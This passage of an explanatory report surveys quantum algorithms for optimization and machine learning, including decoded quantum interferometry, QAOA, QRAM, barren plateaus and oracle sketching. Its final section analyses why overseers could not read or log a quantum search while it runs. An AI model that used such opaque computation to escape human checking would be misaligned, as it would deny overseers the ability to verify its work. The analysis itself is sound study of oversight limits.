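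The gain beyond the square root also depends on the energy landscape. If a single configuration had a low energy and the energies of the others were no guide to finding it, the problem would be a blind search, and the theorem of Bennett and colleagues would limit the speedup to the square root. The energy here is a sum of simple terms, which a quantum computer can simulate efficiently. Some scheduling and layout problems have scores of this kind, but the score that AlphaEvolve gets by running an arbitrary program is not one of them.

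### Fitting polynomials by correcting errors

Decoded quantum interferometry has a stronger theoretical basis but a narrower use. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which turns optimization problems into problems of correcting errors in a coded message.

Their main example is fitting a polynomial to data in a number system that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. There are m points, each with a list of allowed values, and the goal is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. Suppose m is 1,000, n is 200, and each list contains half of all possible values. There are then more than 10^600 polynomials, and a random one takes allowed values at about 500 points. The best known fast classical method picks a polynomial that takes allowed values at 200 chosen points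 and gets about half of the other 800 by luck, for a total of about 600. Decoded quantum interferometry gets about 800.

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. The computer prepares a superposition of many possible patterns of errors in a coded message.
2. For each pattern it calculates a short summary, called the syndrome.
3. It uses a decoder to work out each error pattern from its syndrome, and clears the pattern from memory. Otherwise the leftover patterns would prevent interference, just as a checker's intermediate results do.
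4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the superposition of syndromes into a superposition of polynomials, in which better polynomials have larger amplitudes.

The quality of the result depends on how many errors the decoder can correct. If half of the values are allowed and the decoder can correct errors at a fraction x of the points, the expected score is ½ + √(x(1 − x)). In the example, a standard decoder can correct 100 errors among 1,000 points, so x is 0.1 and the expected score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80%. The decoder is an ordinary classical algorithm, which the quantum computer runs as a reversible circuit.

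Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate that solving a problem too hard for known classical methods would require about 5.7 million Toffoli gates. At 170 microseconds per gate, that would take about 16 minutes. Anyone could check the result by counting points.

As of October 2026, they knew of no fast classical method that beats 600 points in a case like this. Classical methods have done better on problems with less structure. Jordan and colleagues wrote a classical solver that beat their own quantum algorithm on a sparse, unstructured problem. In *Spin Glass Transitions Obstruct Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025), Anschuetz, Gamarnik and Lu argued that the quantum algorithm is unlikely to have an advantage on unstructured problems in general, at least with the best known efficient decoders. In such problems the near-best solutions can split into separate clusters, which many researchers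 expect to stop efficient classical algorithms too. Anschuetz and colleagues also proved that for certain kinds of random problem, approximate message passing, a classical algorithm, does better than the quantum algorithm.

The results have been similar for MaxCut, the problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems* (2026) describes an analysis that found some guarantees for the quantum method on certain graphs but ruled out an advantage in the cases it covered.

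By contrast, Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues proved in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (October 2026) that the method beats every fast classical algorithm on a variant of the polynomial problem. In their setting, no classical algorithm can reliably beat 65% by any fixed margin without calling the checker an enormous number of times. The quantum algorithm scores about 86%, according to the formulas in *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems*.

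These results are compatible because they concern different problems and different access to the data. The proof by Kramer and colleagues assumes that an algorithm can only check whether a particular value is allowed at a particular point. In an actual fitting problem, a classical algorithm can read the lists of allowed values and might find a pattern in them. Stoudenmire and Waintal raised the same issue about Grover's algorithm, but the fitting problem is at least a specific case in which known classical methods do much worse than the quantum algorithm. The fitting problem's known uses are mainly in coding theory and cryptography, and an AI system would benefit only if it had a problem with the same algebraic structure.

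### Quantum annealing

Some people expect quantum annealing to be more useful than Grover's algorithm, because early machines might speed up optimization problems with a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Others doubt this, arguing that annealing is closely related to quantum walks, which extend Grover's algorithm, so its gains should be no larger.

An annealing machine represents a problem as the energy of a set of spins. It starts with a strong sideways magnetic field, for which the lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, and gradually replaces the field with the problem's energy. If the change is slow enough, the spins stay in the lowest-energy state, which at the end represents the best solution. The time needed depends on how small the energy gap between the lowest and next-lowest states becomes during the run. In hard problems the gap can become extremely small, which makes the run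 extremely long.

The doubters' argument has weakened. Incudini and Mazzola's walk uses the same kind of sideways field and appears to gain much more than a square root, so being related to quantum walks does not by itself limit a method to a quadratic speedup. But their method needs an error-corrected computer, and its success would not show that an annealing machine can achieve the same speedup. All three optimization entries in the compendium also rely on algorithms for error-corrected computers.

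One of these, the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), resembles annealing cut into short steps. It alternates between the problem's energy and the sideways field for a fixed number of rounds. Kammerlander and colleagues report results for random 8-SAT, a satisfiability problem in which each condition links eight variables. The running time of a strong classical solver grows as 1.25^n for n variables. With 14 rounds of QAOA, it grows as 1.23^n, and adding amplitude amplification reduces this to 1.11^n. The combined speedup has a degree of about 2.1, nearly all of it from amplitude amplification. By one estimate, break-even would come at 179 variables, with a run of about 15 hours on 74 million physical qubits.

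Another relative of annealing, the short-path algorithm, adds only a weak version of the problem's energy and then jumps to the best solution. In numerical tests on random problems with interactions among three spins, the number of steps it needed grew as about 2^(0.43n) for n spins, compared with 2^(0.5n) for Grover's algorithm. With 100 spins, it would need about 130 times fewer steps. The evidence supports modest gains beyond the square root in some cases, but no general large speedup from annealing.

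### Structure also helps classical solvers

François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki soon found that the feature that made the short-path algorithm fast on some problems also allows similar improvements in classical search. Kammerlander and colleagues now regard a speedup greater than quadratic on those problems as uncertain.

A newer classical algorithm has also narrowed, for some cases, a fourth-degree quantum speedup for finding a hidden string of n bits from noisy clues. Each clue indicates whether the number of 1s among k chosen bits is odd or even, and some clues are wrong. The quantum algorithm uses the clues to build a starting state that already overlaps with the answer, which reduces the number of steps from about n^ℓ, for earlier classical algorithms, to about n^(ℓ/4), where ℓ is larger when there are fewer clues. The newer classical algorithm cuts the quantum advantage to quadratic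 when k is large, but the fourth-degree speedup still stands for small k.

Classical solvers can also be far faster than exhaustive search on typical problems. One example is finding the largest set of points with no lines between them in a random graph. Tests of one standard method suggest that it takes about 2^(0.03n) steps on a graph with n points. With 1,000 points, that is about a billion steps, while Grover's algorithm would need about 2^500.

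Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, measured this effect for satisfiability. They generated random problems meant to resemble industrial ones, with an adjustable amount of structure. In the more structured problems, some variables appear much more often than others, and certain variables tend to appear together. They timed CaDiCaL, a leading classical solver, and calculated how long Grover's algorithm and quantum backtracking would take on the same kinds of problem.

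The table gives their results for conditions that link 11 variables each. A value of 0.5 means that the time grows as 2^(0.5n).

| Amount of structure | CaDiCaL | Quantum backtracking, to find a solution | Grover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Low | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With 100 variables and a lot of structure, the classical time grows by a factor of about 260 and the time for Grover's algorithm by about 2 × 10^15. Grover's algorithm gains nothing from structure because it searches blindly on every problem. Quantum backtracking benefits somewhat from structure, but it speeds up an older classical method. Modern solvers such as CaDiCaL also learn from contradictions, adding a condition each time to avoid repeating the mistake.

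Quantum backtracking scaled better than the classical solver CaDiCaL, but not by enough to be useful. On problems with little structure, it would take longer than the age of the universe to overtake CaDiCaL, even with T gates that take only ten nanoseconds. A version that only reports whether a solution exists did better, but most applications need the solution itself.

Within a one-day limit, only Grover's algorithm beat the classical solver, and only on problems with almost no structure and with many T gates running in parallel. If the gates had to run one after another, no quantum algorithm won within a day on any of the problems. The exact times are extrapolated, but the overall pattern held across many kinds of problem. This pattern counts against quantum search in AI, because a learned guide works well only on problems with structure it can learn.

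### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems changed the theoretical comparison for satisfiability by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced this hypothesis in 1999. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, in which each condition links three variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c greater than zero. An OpenAI model refuted it, and Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for Anthropic's refutation with no human input while writing 14 million tokens.

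According to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for any fixed k in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually overtakes Grover's.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the constant factor were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would fall below one half only for problems with more than 2^256 (about 10^77) variables. The thresholds for the actual algorithm are far higher. Szeider calculated that the version with this running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables.

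After the refutation, neither Grover's 2^(n/2) nor the 1.11^n of QAOA with amplitude amplification is a theoretical advantage over the best classical algorithm for fixed k as problems grow without limit. Some arguments about related problems have also lost their support. For example, Kammerlander and colleagues relied on the strong form of the hypothesis when they wrote that no classical algorithm can improve on exhaustive search for certain optimization problems in the limit of large k. Such claims may still be true, but they need a different justification.

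The refutation does not affect the theorem about blind search, which does not depend on the hypothesis. It also does not affect comparisons at practical sizes, such as the estimate for 179 variables, because no one would run the new algorithm on a problem that small.

It also leaves many other hard problems no easier. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for subset sum, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a target, or for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through n cities. The best classical algorithms for these still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, respectively. One can rewrite both as 3-SAT, but the rewritten version has many more variables. If n cities became n² variables, for instance, an algorithm somewhat faster than 2^(n²) could still be far slower than 2^n.

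Satisfiability is also still open when the conditions can be any length. *QSETH strikes again* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the conjecture that a quantum computer can do little better than 2^(n/2) steps on such formulas, and derives a similar limit for k-SAT when k grows in proportion to log n. The new algorithms are for fixed k, so they refute neither statement. Chen and colleagues also expect no square-root speedup for counting all the solutions, which would take a quantum computer about 2^n steps if their conjecture is right. For fixed k, the new classical algorithms can count solutions as well as find them.

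The discovery also shows that AI can improve the classical algorithms that quantum search has to beat, although AI has found a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems too. Anyone who predicts a quantum advantage years ahead therefore has to allow for classical methods not yet invented, especially for problems with structure that existing methods don't fully exploit.

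## Training and storing the model itself on quantum hardware

In the searches described so far, a quantum computer looks for an answer, and the trained model either stays on ordinary chips or runs as a converted classical circuit. A more ambitious idea is to build the model out of qubits from the start. Training is also a search, but among functions instead of answers. Each setting of a neural network's weights defines one function from inputs to outputs, and training looks for a setting whose outputs fit the data.

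A quantum model, often called a variational circuit, computes with quantum gates. The input sets the angles of some gates, training adjusts the angles of others, and the output is an average over many measurements.

### What is larger, and what is not

Quantum hardware does not increase the number of possible models. A circuit with 100 adjustable angles, each stored to eight bits, has 2^800 settings, as many as a classical network with 100 eight-bit weights and far fewer than one with a billion. A classical computer with enough time and memory could compute anything a quantum circuit can.

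Quantum hardware may enlarge the set of functions that a model can compute efficiently. A circuit on 60 qubits works with 2^60 amplitudes, and a classical model might need an enormous amount of memory or time to compute some of the same functions. Whether any of those functions are useful depends on the data.

Amplitudes are also a poor place to store an ordinary model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, and 39 qubits have enough amplitudes to store each weight in its own amplitude. But Holevo's bound limits what can be retrieved from 39 qubits to 39 bits. Loading the weights would take roughly one gate per weight, since each gate has only a few adjustable numbers. If each gate took as long as a Toffoli gate (170 microseconds) and they ran one after another, loading the model would take about two years. The computer would have to load it again after every measurement.

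### Loading data and reading out results

Much of the early optimism about quantum machine learning came from an algorithm for solving linear equations, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. Many standard methods for fitting a model to data involve solving such equations. The algorithm's running time can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of the number of unknowns, and the solution to a system with a million unknowns can be stored in the amplitudes of 20 qubits.

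Scott Aaronson's 2015 article "Read the fine print" lists four requirements for this speedup. The computer must be able to load the data into a superposition quickly. The matrix of coefficients must be easy to apply, which usually means most of its entries are zero. Small changes in the data must not change the solution much. The user must need only a summary of the solution, such as a weighted sum of the unknowns. Loading a million arbitrary numbers takes about a million steps, and reading out a million unknowns takes at least about a million runs, so either one cancels the exponential gain.

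The algorithm is still sound, but it lacks applications. In a 2025 perspective quoted in the newsletter post *Quantum advantage on classical data*, Babbush and others said they knew of no paper with a promising real-world use of the algorithm that gives more than a quadratic speedup, even though more than 4,000 papers had cited the algorithm.

### Quantum random-access memory

Many proposals avoid the loading problem by assuming quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory takes an address and returns the item stored there, while QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and return a superposition of the matching items. In the best-known design, the "bucket brigade", the address passes down a tree of routers that each direct it left or right. With a billion items, each path is about 30 routers long, but the tree needs about a billion routers. *Technical analysis of the Resource-efficient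 Quantum Walkers Quantum Random Access Memory* (2026) confirms that every QRAM design needs nodes in proportion to the number of items.

Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, distinguish active QRAM, which needs outside control for every query, from passive QRAM, which does not. They find that active QRAM removes most of the advantage of quantum linear algebra, because the classical hardware that controls a billion routers could often solve the problem directly. They also conclude that passive QRAM that uses few resources is unlikely to work at large scale with existing proposals.

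Error correction makes this worse. According to *Oracle Distillation* (2026), a QRAM built from fault-tolerant gates needs roughly N gates each time it accesses a memory of N items, which cancels the advantage of Grover's algorithm. To search a million stored items, the algorithm would make about 800 queries of a million gates each, while a classical computer could read all the items in a million steps. A search through a library of known molecules would have this problem, but the searches in earlier sections don't, because the computer generates each candidate from a string of choices instead of storing the whole list.

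Researchers have since run a bucket-brigade QRAM on a superconducting processor (*Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, 2025). For fault-tolerant machines, the survey *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) favours a method that purifies the output of a noisy QRAM and then teleports it into an error-corrected computer. The quantum work grows very slowly with the size of the memory, but a classical computer has to update the memory after each attempt, which takes time proportional to the memory's size.

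### Classical algorithms that removed the gap

Even with fast loading, some claimed exponential speedups turned out not to be exponential. One quantum algorithm recommended products to customers by finding patterns in a table of their preferences, and seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm whose running time also grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

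Tang's algorithm relies on how the quantum computer gets its data. A data structure that lets a quantum computer prepare a superposition quickly also lets a classical computer pick entries at random, favoring larger ones. If a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, a modest number of these samples is enough. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (Tang, 2019), Tang adds that preparing the input may take so long that the quantum algorithm is no faster than a classical one, and considers this typical of the field.

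Tang later applied the same idea to principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main direction in which data vary. Tang's results removed many claimed quantum advantages, but quantum computers may still have a fixed-power speedup on these problems. The classical method also doesn't cover the sparse equations with many independent patterns for which the 2009 algorithm works best.

### Barren plateaus

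Variational circuits avoid some of these difficulties because they can be small and need not load a whole data set at once, but they can be hard to train. To improve a model, the computer estimates how its error would change if each angle changed slightly. In many circuits, that change shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, until the error barely varies with the angles. This is called a barren plateau.

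Suppose the variance of the signal halves with every added qubit. With 40 qubits, a typical signal is about one millionth. The uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so the computer needs about a trillion runs to detect the signal. With 60 qubits, it needs about a million trillion.

In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) explain that barren plateaus arise because the error depends on the overlap between two objects in an exponentially large space, and such overlaps are usually tiny. Circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus tend to confine the computation to a small part of that space. A classical computer can often track that part, though it sometimes needs initial measurements from a quantum computer.

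*Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) gives an example. If a circuit treats all n of its qubits alike, its state can stay within a space of n + 1 dimensions. For 100 qubits, a classical computer then needs to track only 101 amplitudes instead of 2^100.

Cerezo and colleagues examined widely used circuits case by case and did not prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate. They also constructed a contrived exception. Good starting angles might also help, and a classical simulation can be possible in principle but still take too long. The review *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that, given their argument, anyone who claims an advantage must now prove it, which seems right.

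### A trainable quantum sequence model

*Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* (Anschuetz and Gao, 2024; published in *Quantum* in January 2026) meets part of that burden. Its model reads a sequence one token at a time and writes another sequence, much as a translation program does. At each step, small classical networks determine the operation applied to a quantum memory, and a measurement gives the next output. The model avoids barren plateaus, and the number of gates per step does not grow with the size of the memory.

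For a memory of n qubits and any fixed k, they constructed a task that the quantum model can do perfectly and proved that a classical network needs at least "n choose k" (the number of ways to pick k things from n) minus one neurons for the same task. With 100 qubits and k = 5, that is about 75 million neurons. The proof covers Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, under mild assumptions about how smoothly the network responds to its input.

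The gap comes from contextuality. In this task, the right output for a token depends so strongly on the other tokens that no small set of fixed meanings works. Anschuetz and Gao call the system a quantum language model and suggest that ambiguous text might suit it. But they chose the task to prove the gap, and each sequence has about as many tokens as there are classical neurons, or roughly 75 million in the example above. They have not shown that ordinary language has enough contextuality for the advantage to matter.

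### How quantum models do in benchmarks

On ordinary data sets, quantum models have mostly matched classical ones or done worse. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 well-known quantum models on up to 160 small data sets, using classical simulations of at most 18 qubits. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left its performance unchanged or improved it, so the distinctively quantum part may have contributed little to its performance. Nearly all the quantum models did particularly badly on the simplest task, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes.

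Earlier papers had given a very different impression. Bowles and colleagues looked at 55 that used the word "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it had not.

They showed how selective reporting could produce this pattern. In their example, classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models score 0.55. Each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models but publishes only the best, which raises the published quantum average to 0.74.

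In more recent comparisons, quantum models have come closer to classical ones but have not overtaken them. In *Matched but Not Better* (2026), no quantum model significantly beat any of five tuned classical models on six sets of clinical data. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for seven pairs of models. *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026), a benchmark on detecting network intrusions, found classical models level or ahead overall, but a small hybrid model did better on one task when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

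One contrary study, *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026), reports that quantum models beat classical ones at recognizing handwritten digits, by a margin that grows with the amount of data. Bowles and colleagues had warned about results on these images, because most quantum studies shrink them to fit a small circuit, and the well-known classical scores don't apply to the shrunken versions.

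These experiments show that replacing a neural network with a small quantum circuit brings no general benefit. They cannot rule out an advantage on quantum computers too large to simulate.

### Learning from a stream of data

The strongest recent case for quantum machine learning is about memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) introduces quantum oracle sketching, a way to give a quantum computer access to ordinary data in superposition without a QRAM.

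Suppose a data set has 1,000 addresses, each marked "yes" or "no", and examples arrive in random order. The computer has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every "yes" address, which means turning it by 180 degrees. If 100,000 examples arrive, each address comes up about 100 times. Every time a "yes" example arrives, the computer turns the amplitude at that address by 1.8 degrees and discards the example. By the end, the "yes" amplitudes have turned by about 180 degrees without the computer ever storing the data set.

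Some addresses come up 90 times and others 110, so the result is approximate. The error after M examples from N addresses is about N/M, because examples with different addresses act on separate parts of the superposition. For random operations in general, the error can be as large as N²/M, up to a constant factor.

This gives the computer a single query to the data. An algorithm that makes Q queries needs a new batch of examples for each query, and each batch must be Q times more accurate. The total is therefore about NQ²/ε examples, where ε is the error allowed in the final result. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can do substantially better.

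That limit rules the method out for Grover's algorithm. Searching N addresses takes about √N queries, which would require on the order of N² examples. For a million addresses, that is a trillion examples, while a classical computer would typically come across the right address within a few million examples.

The method suits algorithms that need very few queries. One such algorithm trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and uses the sum to choose between two labels. The quantum computer encodes these weights in the amplitudes of a quantum state. It prepares this state many times and measures each copy in a randomly chosen way that preserves the signs of the weights. The results form a compact record called a classical shadow, from which an ordinary computer can predict the label of any new input that has few non-zero features.

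Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log D, where D is the number of features, while a classical machine that can handle every such data set needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D. The proof uses data in which each useful fact is spread over several blocks of examples, so a machine has to store parts of one block until the next arrives. A machine with too little memory loses the facts and can't recover them, even with unlimited computing time. The result depends on no unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

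If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory also needs vastly more examples, but one that can store the whole data set does not.

### What the memory saving costs

The team used the method to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and to distinguish types of blood cell by the gene activity measured in single cells. By its count, the quantum method needs fewer than 60 logical qubits. At the same accuracy, classical methods that process data as a stream need about 10,000 times as much memory, and those that store all the data need about a million times as much.

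The number of qubits needed grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. By the paper's formula, 50,000 reviews with 100,000 possible words, of which at most 1,000 appear in any one review, would take 50 logical qubits. Doubling both the number of reviews and the number of possible words would add only two.

The team ran these tests on classical computers, relying on its proof that the quantum method reaches the exact solution. It calculated that solution classically and counted the qubits a quantum computer would need. The comparison treats one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, although a logical qubit takes far more hardware. The data that the quantum computer avoids storing amounts to 60 million numbers (a million times 60), or about 240 megabytes, which an ordinary phone could hold. The saving would be valuable only for far larger data sets.

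The tests assumed that every method had as many examples and as much time as it needed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a naive estimate from their theorems gives an impractical number of examples, perhaps 100 million passes through the data in an unfavourable case. For 50,000 reviews, that is five trillion examples. Even at one Toffoli gate per example, processing them would take about 27 years. The number of examples actually needed may be much lower, because a classifier can tolerate many small errors, but nobody has yet simulated the complete circuits. The team also accepts that a classical computer with enough memory to store the data may well be faster.

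Zhao writes in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would require data and processing time on the same scale. A more realistic example in the post is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and has to discard nearly all of it. The memory saving would help there, but speed is a serious obstacle. One petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second, while a quantum computer at the gate speed assumed above performs about 6,000 Toffoli gates a second. Zhao and colleagues hope to run many of the operations in parallel.

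*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) adds that the quantum state has to survive while the whole stream arrives, and that the machine has to accept new data in the middle of a computation, which today's quantum computers generally can't do. Preparing the circuit in advance avoids both problems but loses the proven memory advantage, because a classical computer then has to build and store the circuit.

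Markidis tried this second approach in a simulation that matched related DNA sequences. It found the right family 99% of the time using about half as many examples as the data contained, so a rough version of the data can be good enough. But even a smaller problem with nine qubits needed about 398,000 two-qubit gates, far too many for today's error-prone processors. Better circuit design would reduce that number, but the reduction would have to be enormous for these processors to run the circuit.

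The newsletter post on the result notes that Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose classical methods for comparison and postponed comparisons with methods tuned to each data set. They did test several alternatives, including two that adapt to the data, and the large gap remained. The theorem seems secure, but its practical value depends on finding a task where memory is scarce, data are plentiful and a slow answer is acceptable.

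### Data that are already quantum

A quantum computer has a clearer advantage when the data come from a quantum experiment, because they don't need to be converted from ordinary numbers into quantum states. An ordinary experiment measures each quantum system separately and sends the results to a classical computer. A quantum computer could instead store several copies of the system's state and measure them together, which can reveal relationships that separate measurements would need exponentially many repetitions to find.

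Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved such a gap in 2022 and demonstrated it with 40 superconducting qubits. Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe these advantages as rigorous but probably too specialized to affect everyday life much. They could still matter to an AI system that designs materials or molecules, because accurate data about quantum behaviour would improve its checker or its learned guide, which could remain classical.

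### What this offers a large language model

Zhao writes that the oracle sketching results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. The method covers linear classifiers and similar tools, while a language model passes its input through many layers of non-linear operations.

Gundlach and colleagues looked at whether quantum algorithms could speed up the operations inside such a model. One is attention, in which the model compares every token with every other. If a text has a million tokens and each depends on only 100 others, the quantum algorithm they cite takes about 100 times fewer steps than ordinary attention. For multiplying two square matrices, a quantum algorithm could reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of roughly the matrix's width, which is about 16,000 in the largest Llama 3 model. Both reductions are far smaller than the 10^13-fold slowdown they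 estimate for quantum hardware, and both algorithms would need QRAM to read the model's weights.

Some researchers have proposed methods for exponentially faster training, but Gundlach and colleagues are highly skeptical of them. One method requires most of the weights to be zero and training to proceed in very small steps. Another applies to extremely wide networks and gives the answers a trained network would give, without producing weights that a classical computer could use.

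They are more hopeful about preparing the training data. Developers sort documents into clusters to remove duplicates and pick out useful examples. A classical program does this in time proportional to the number of documents. A quantum clustering algorithm could take time that hardly grows with that number, which would be a very large gain for data sets of around 10^13 tokens. It would work only if the documents formed clear clusters and a QRAM could hold every document.

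## In what sense a quantum search would be opaque

The third premise of the claim is that people would find a quantum search harder to follow or check than the search it replaced. This could mean that they can't read the machine's state while it runs, that they get an answer without a reason for it, or that they can't check whether the answer is right. These problems don't always occur together. If anyone can check the answer, it matters little that the state is unreadable. An answer that nobody can check is still a problem even if the machine logs every step.

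| Computation | Can people read the state during the run? | Does the answer come with a reason? | Can a classical computer check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover search for a proof | No | The proof is an argument, but there is no record of the search | Yes, if the search finds a proof |
| Quantum model that classifies pictures | No | No, but separate tests can supply a partial one | Yes, on pictures with known labels |
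| Simulation that no classical computer can reproduce | No | No, the result is usually a number | Only through a special protocol |

### Why nobody can read the state

A programmer can pause a classical program, copy its memory and let it continue, but can't generally do this on a quantum computer because the copying step fails. Suppose a device copies a qubit correctly when the qubit is 0 or 1, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device turns the "plus" state, with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, into |00⟩/√2 + |11⟩/√2. Two true copies of "plus" would have an amplitude of ½ for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. The device instead links the two qubits so that they always give the same reading. More generally, the no-cloning theorem shows that no device can copy every unknown quantum state.

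Measuring the original state damages it. With four candidates, Grover's algorithm finds the accepted one with certainty after one round. If someone measures the qubits just after the checker has run, they see one of the four candidates at random, and the superposition collapses to that candidate. Finishing the round then gives each candidate a probability of ¼, which is no better than guessing.

If an overseer looked at a search over forty yes-or-no choices every 1,000 rounds, they would nearly always see a random wrong candidate, and the search would have to start again each time. The search would then need about 275 million rounds on average instead of 820,000.

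The overseer could instead run the same computation many times, stop it at the same point each time, and estimate the amplitudes from different kinds of measurement. But each run on n qubits yields at most n bits, and there are 2^n amplitudes. Sevilla and Moreno note that the number of runs grows at least in proportion to 2^n, which for forty qubits is on the order of a trillion. Reconstructing the state halfway through the search would take about 4.5 × 10^17 rounds, while a classical search of every candidate takes only 1.1 × 10^12 checks.

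An overseer needs fewer runs if they know what the state should be and only want to estimate how closely the actual state matches it. A standard test does this, and the number of runs it needs depends on the precision required, not on the number of qubits. An estimate to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 runs.

In Grover's algorithm, the state also contains little worth reading. After any number of rounds, all the rejected candidates share one amplitude and all the accepted ones share another. Anyone who knows how many candidates there are of each kind can calculate both amplitudes, so they would be missing only which candidates the checker accepts. With a learned guide, each candidate starts with an amplitude set by the guide, which the search multiplies by one of two factors, depending on whether the checker accepts the candidate.

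The checker is ordinary logic rebuilt from Toffoli gates, so a programmer can also see its intermediate results by running it on a laptop, one candidate at a time. The whole circuit is a list of gates that a classical computer stores before the run, so engineers can read it, test it on small problems and prove things about it. If the guide is a neural network, it is as hard to understand as before, but engineers can still run it on classical chips and study its activity there.

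Following one branch of the superposition on a laptop can explain the results of some quantum computations, but not those of a simulation of a material, where the branches interfere throughout the run.

### An answer without a record of the search

A classical tree search can record every partial solution it tried and why it abandoned each one. For a Sudoku, it might record that a 7 in the top-left cell led to a contradiction nine steps later. A quantum search returns the completed grid without the tree. Wichert points out that the quantum algorithm, like quantum backtracking, constructs the tree as it runs and never stores it as a readable data structure. He suggests sampling from outside to estimate the tree's shape. The estimate helps to set the number of rounds, but it doesn't reveal why particular branches failed.

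Losing this record is tolerable when the task is to find a proof, because the proof is itself an argument for the theorem and a proof checker can verify it line by line. A program can also retrace its steps and list the alternatives at each one. The mathematician doesn't learn which other approaches failed or came close, but nobody would read a classical search's log of a trillion failed attempts anyway. The mathematician may also find the proof unilluminating. If the quantum search starts from equal amplitudes, it picks at random among all the proofs the checker accepts, including any padded with irrelevant steps, though a classical search that stops at the first valid proof can return a padded one too.

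A record of the search matters more when the search finds nothing. Modern satisfiability solvers such as CaDiCaL can write out a proof that no solution exists, which a separate program can check. A quantum search that finds nothing gives only statistical evidence that there is no solution, and only if the hardware worked correctly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether any sequence of ten commands makes a control program fail. Anyone can test a sequence that the quantum search finds, but if it finds none, the developer has no record to inspect and has to trust the machine.

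### Explaining a quantum model

A quantum model that classifies pictures returns a label without explaining it. A neural network does the same, but researchers can record its activity at every layer. Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024) stress in *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* that storing intermediate information destroys a quantum computation. They adapted a popular method for explaining neural networks, which starts from the output and passes credit for it back through the layers. The quantum version must store intermediate states in classical memory, and a single state of 60 qubits would fill about 18 million terabytes.

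Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs carry over more easily. A researcher can cover part of a picture and see how the output changes. A more systematic method uses Shapley values, from game theory, which average the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, so researchers use a sample of them.

These methods take longer with a quantum model because detecting a small change in its averaged output takes many runs. They may not work at all if the model has a barren plateau.

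Gil-Fuster and colleagues also see one way quantum models could be easier to explain than neural networks. Linear models are comparatively easy to explain, and the gates of a quantum circuit act linearly on the state, whereas a neural network applies a non-linear function at every layer.

Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, built an image classifier that uses this. A simplified one-qubit example shows how their explanations work. Suppose the input has amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, and the circuit is a Hadamard step. The probability of reading 0 is (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98, which is 0.48 above the 0.5 that an uninformative input would give. Expanding the square gives 0.18 from the first amplitude, 0.32 from the second and 0.48 from the two together. The method splits the joint part equally, which brings the amplitudes' shares to 0.42 and 0.56. It then subtracts their shares of the uninformative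 0.5, which are 0.18 and 0.32. Each amplitude therefore contributed 0.24, and the two contributions add up exactly to 0.48.

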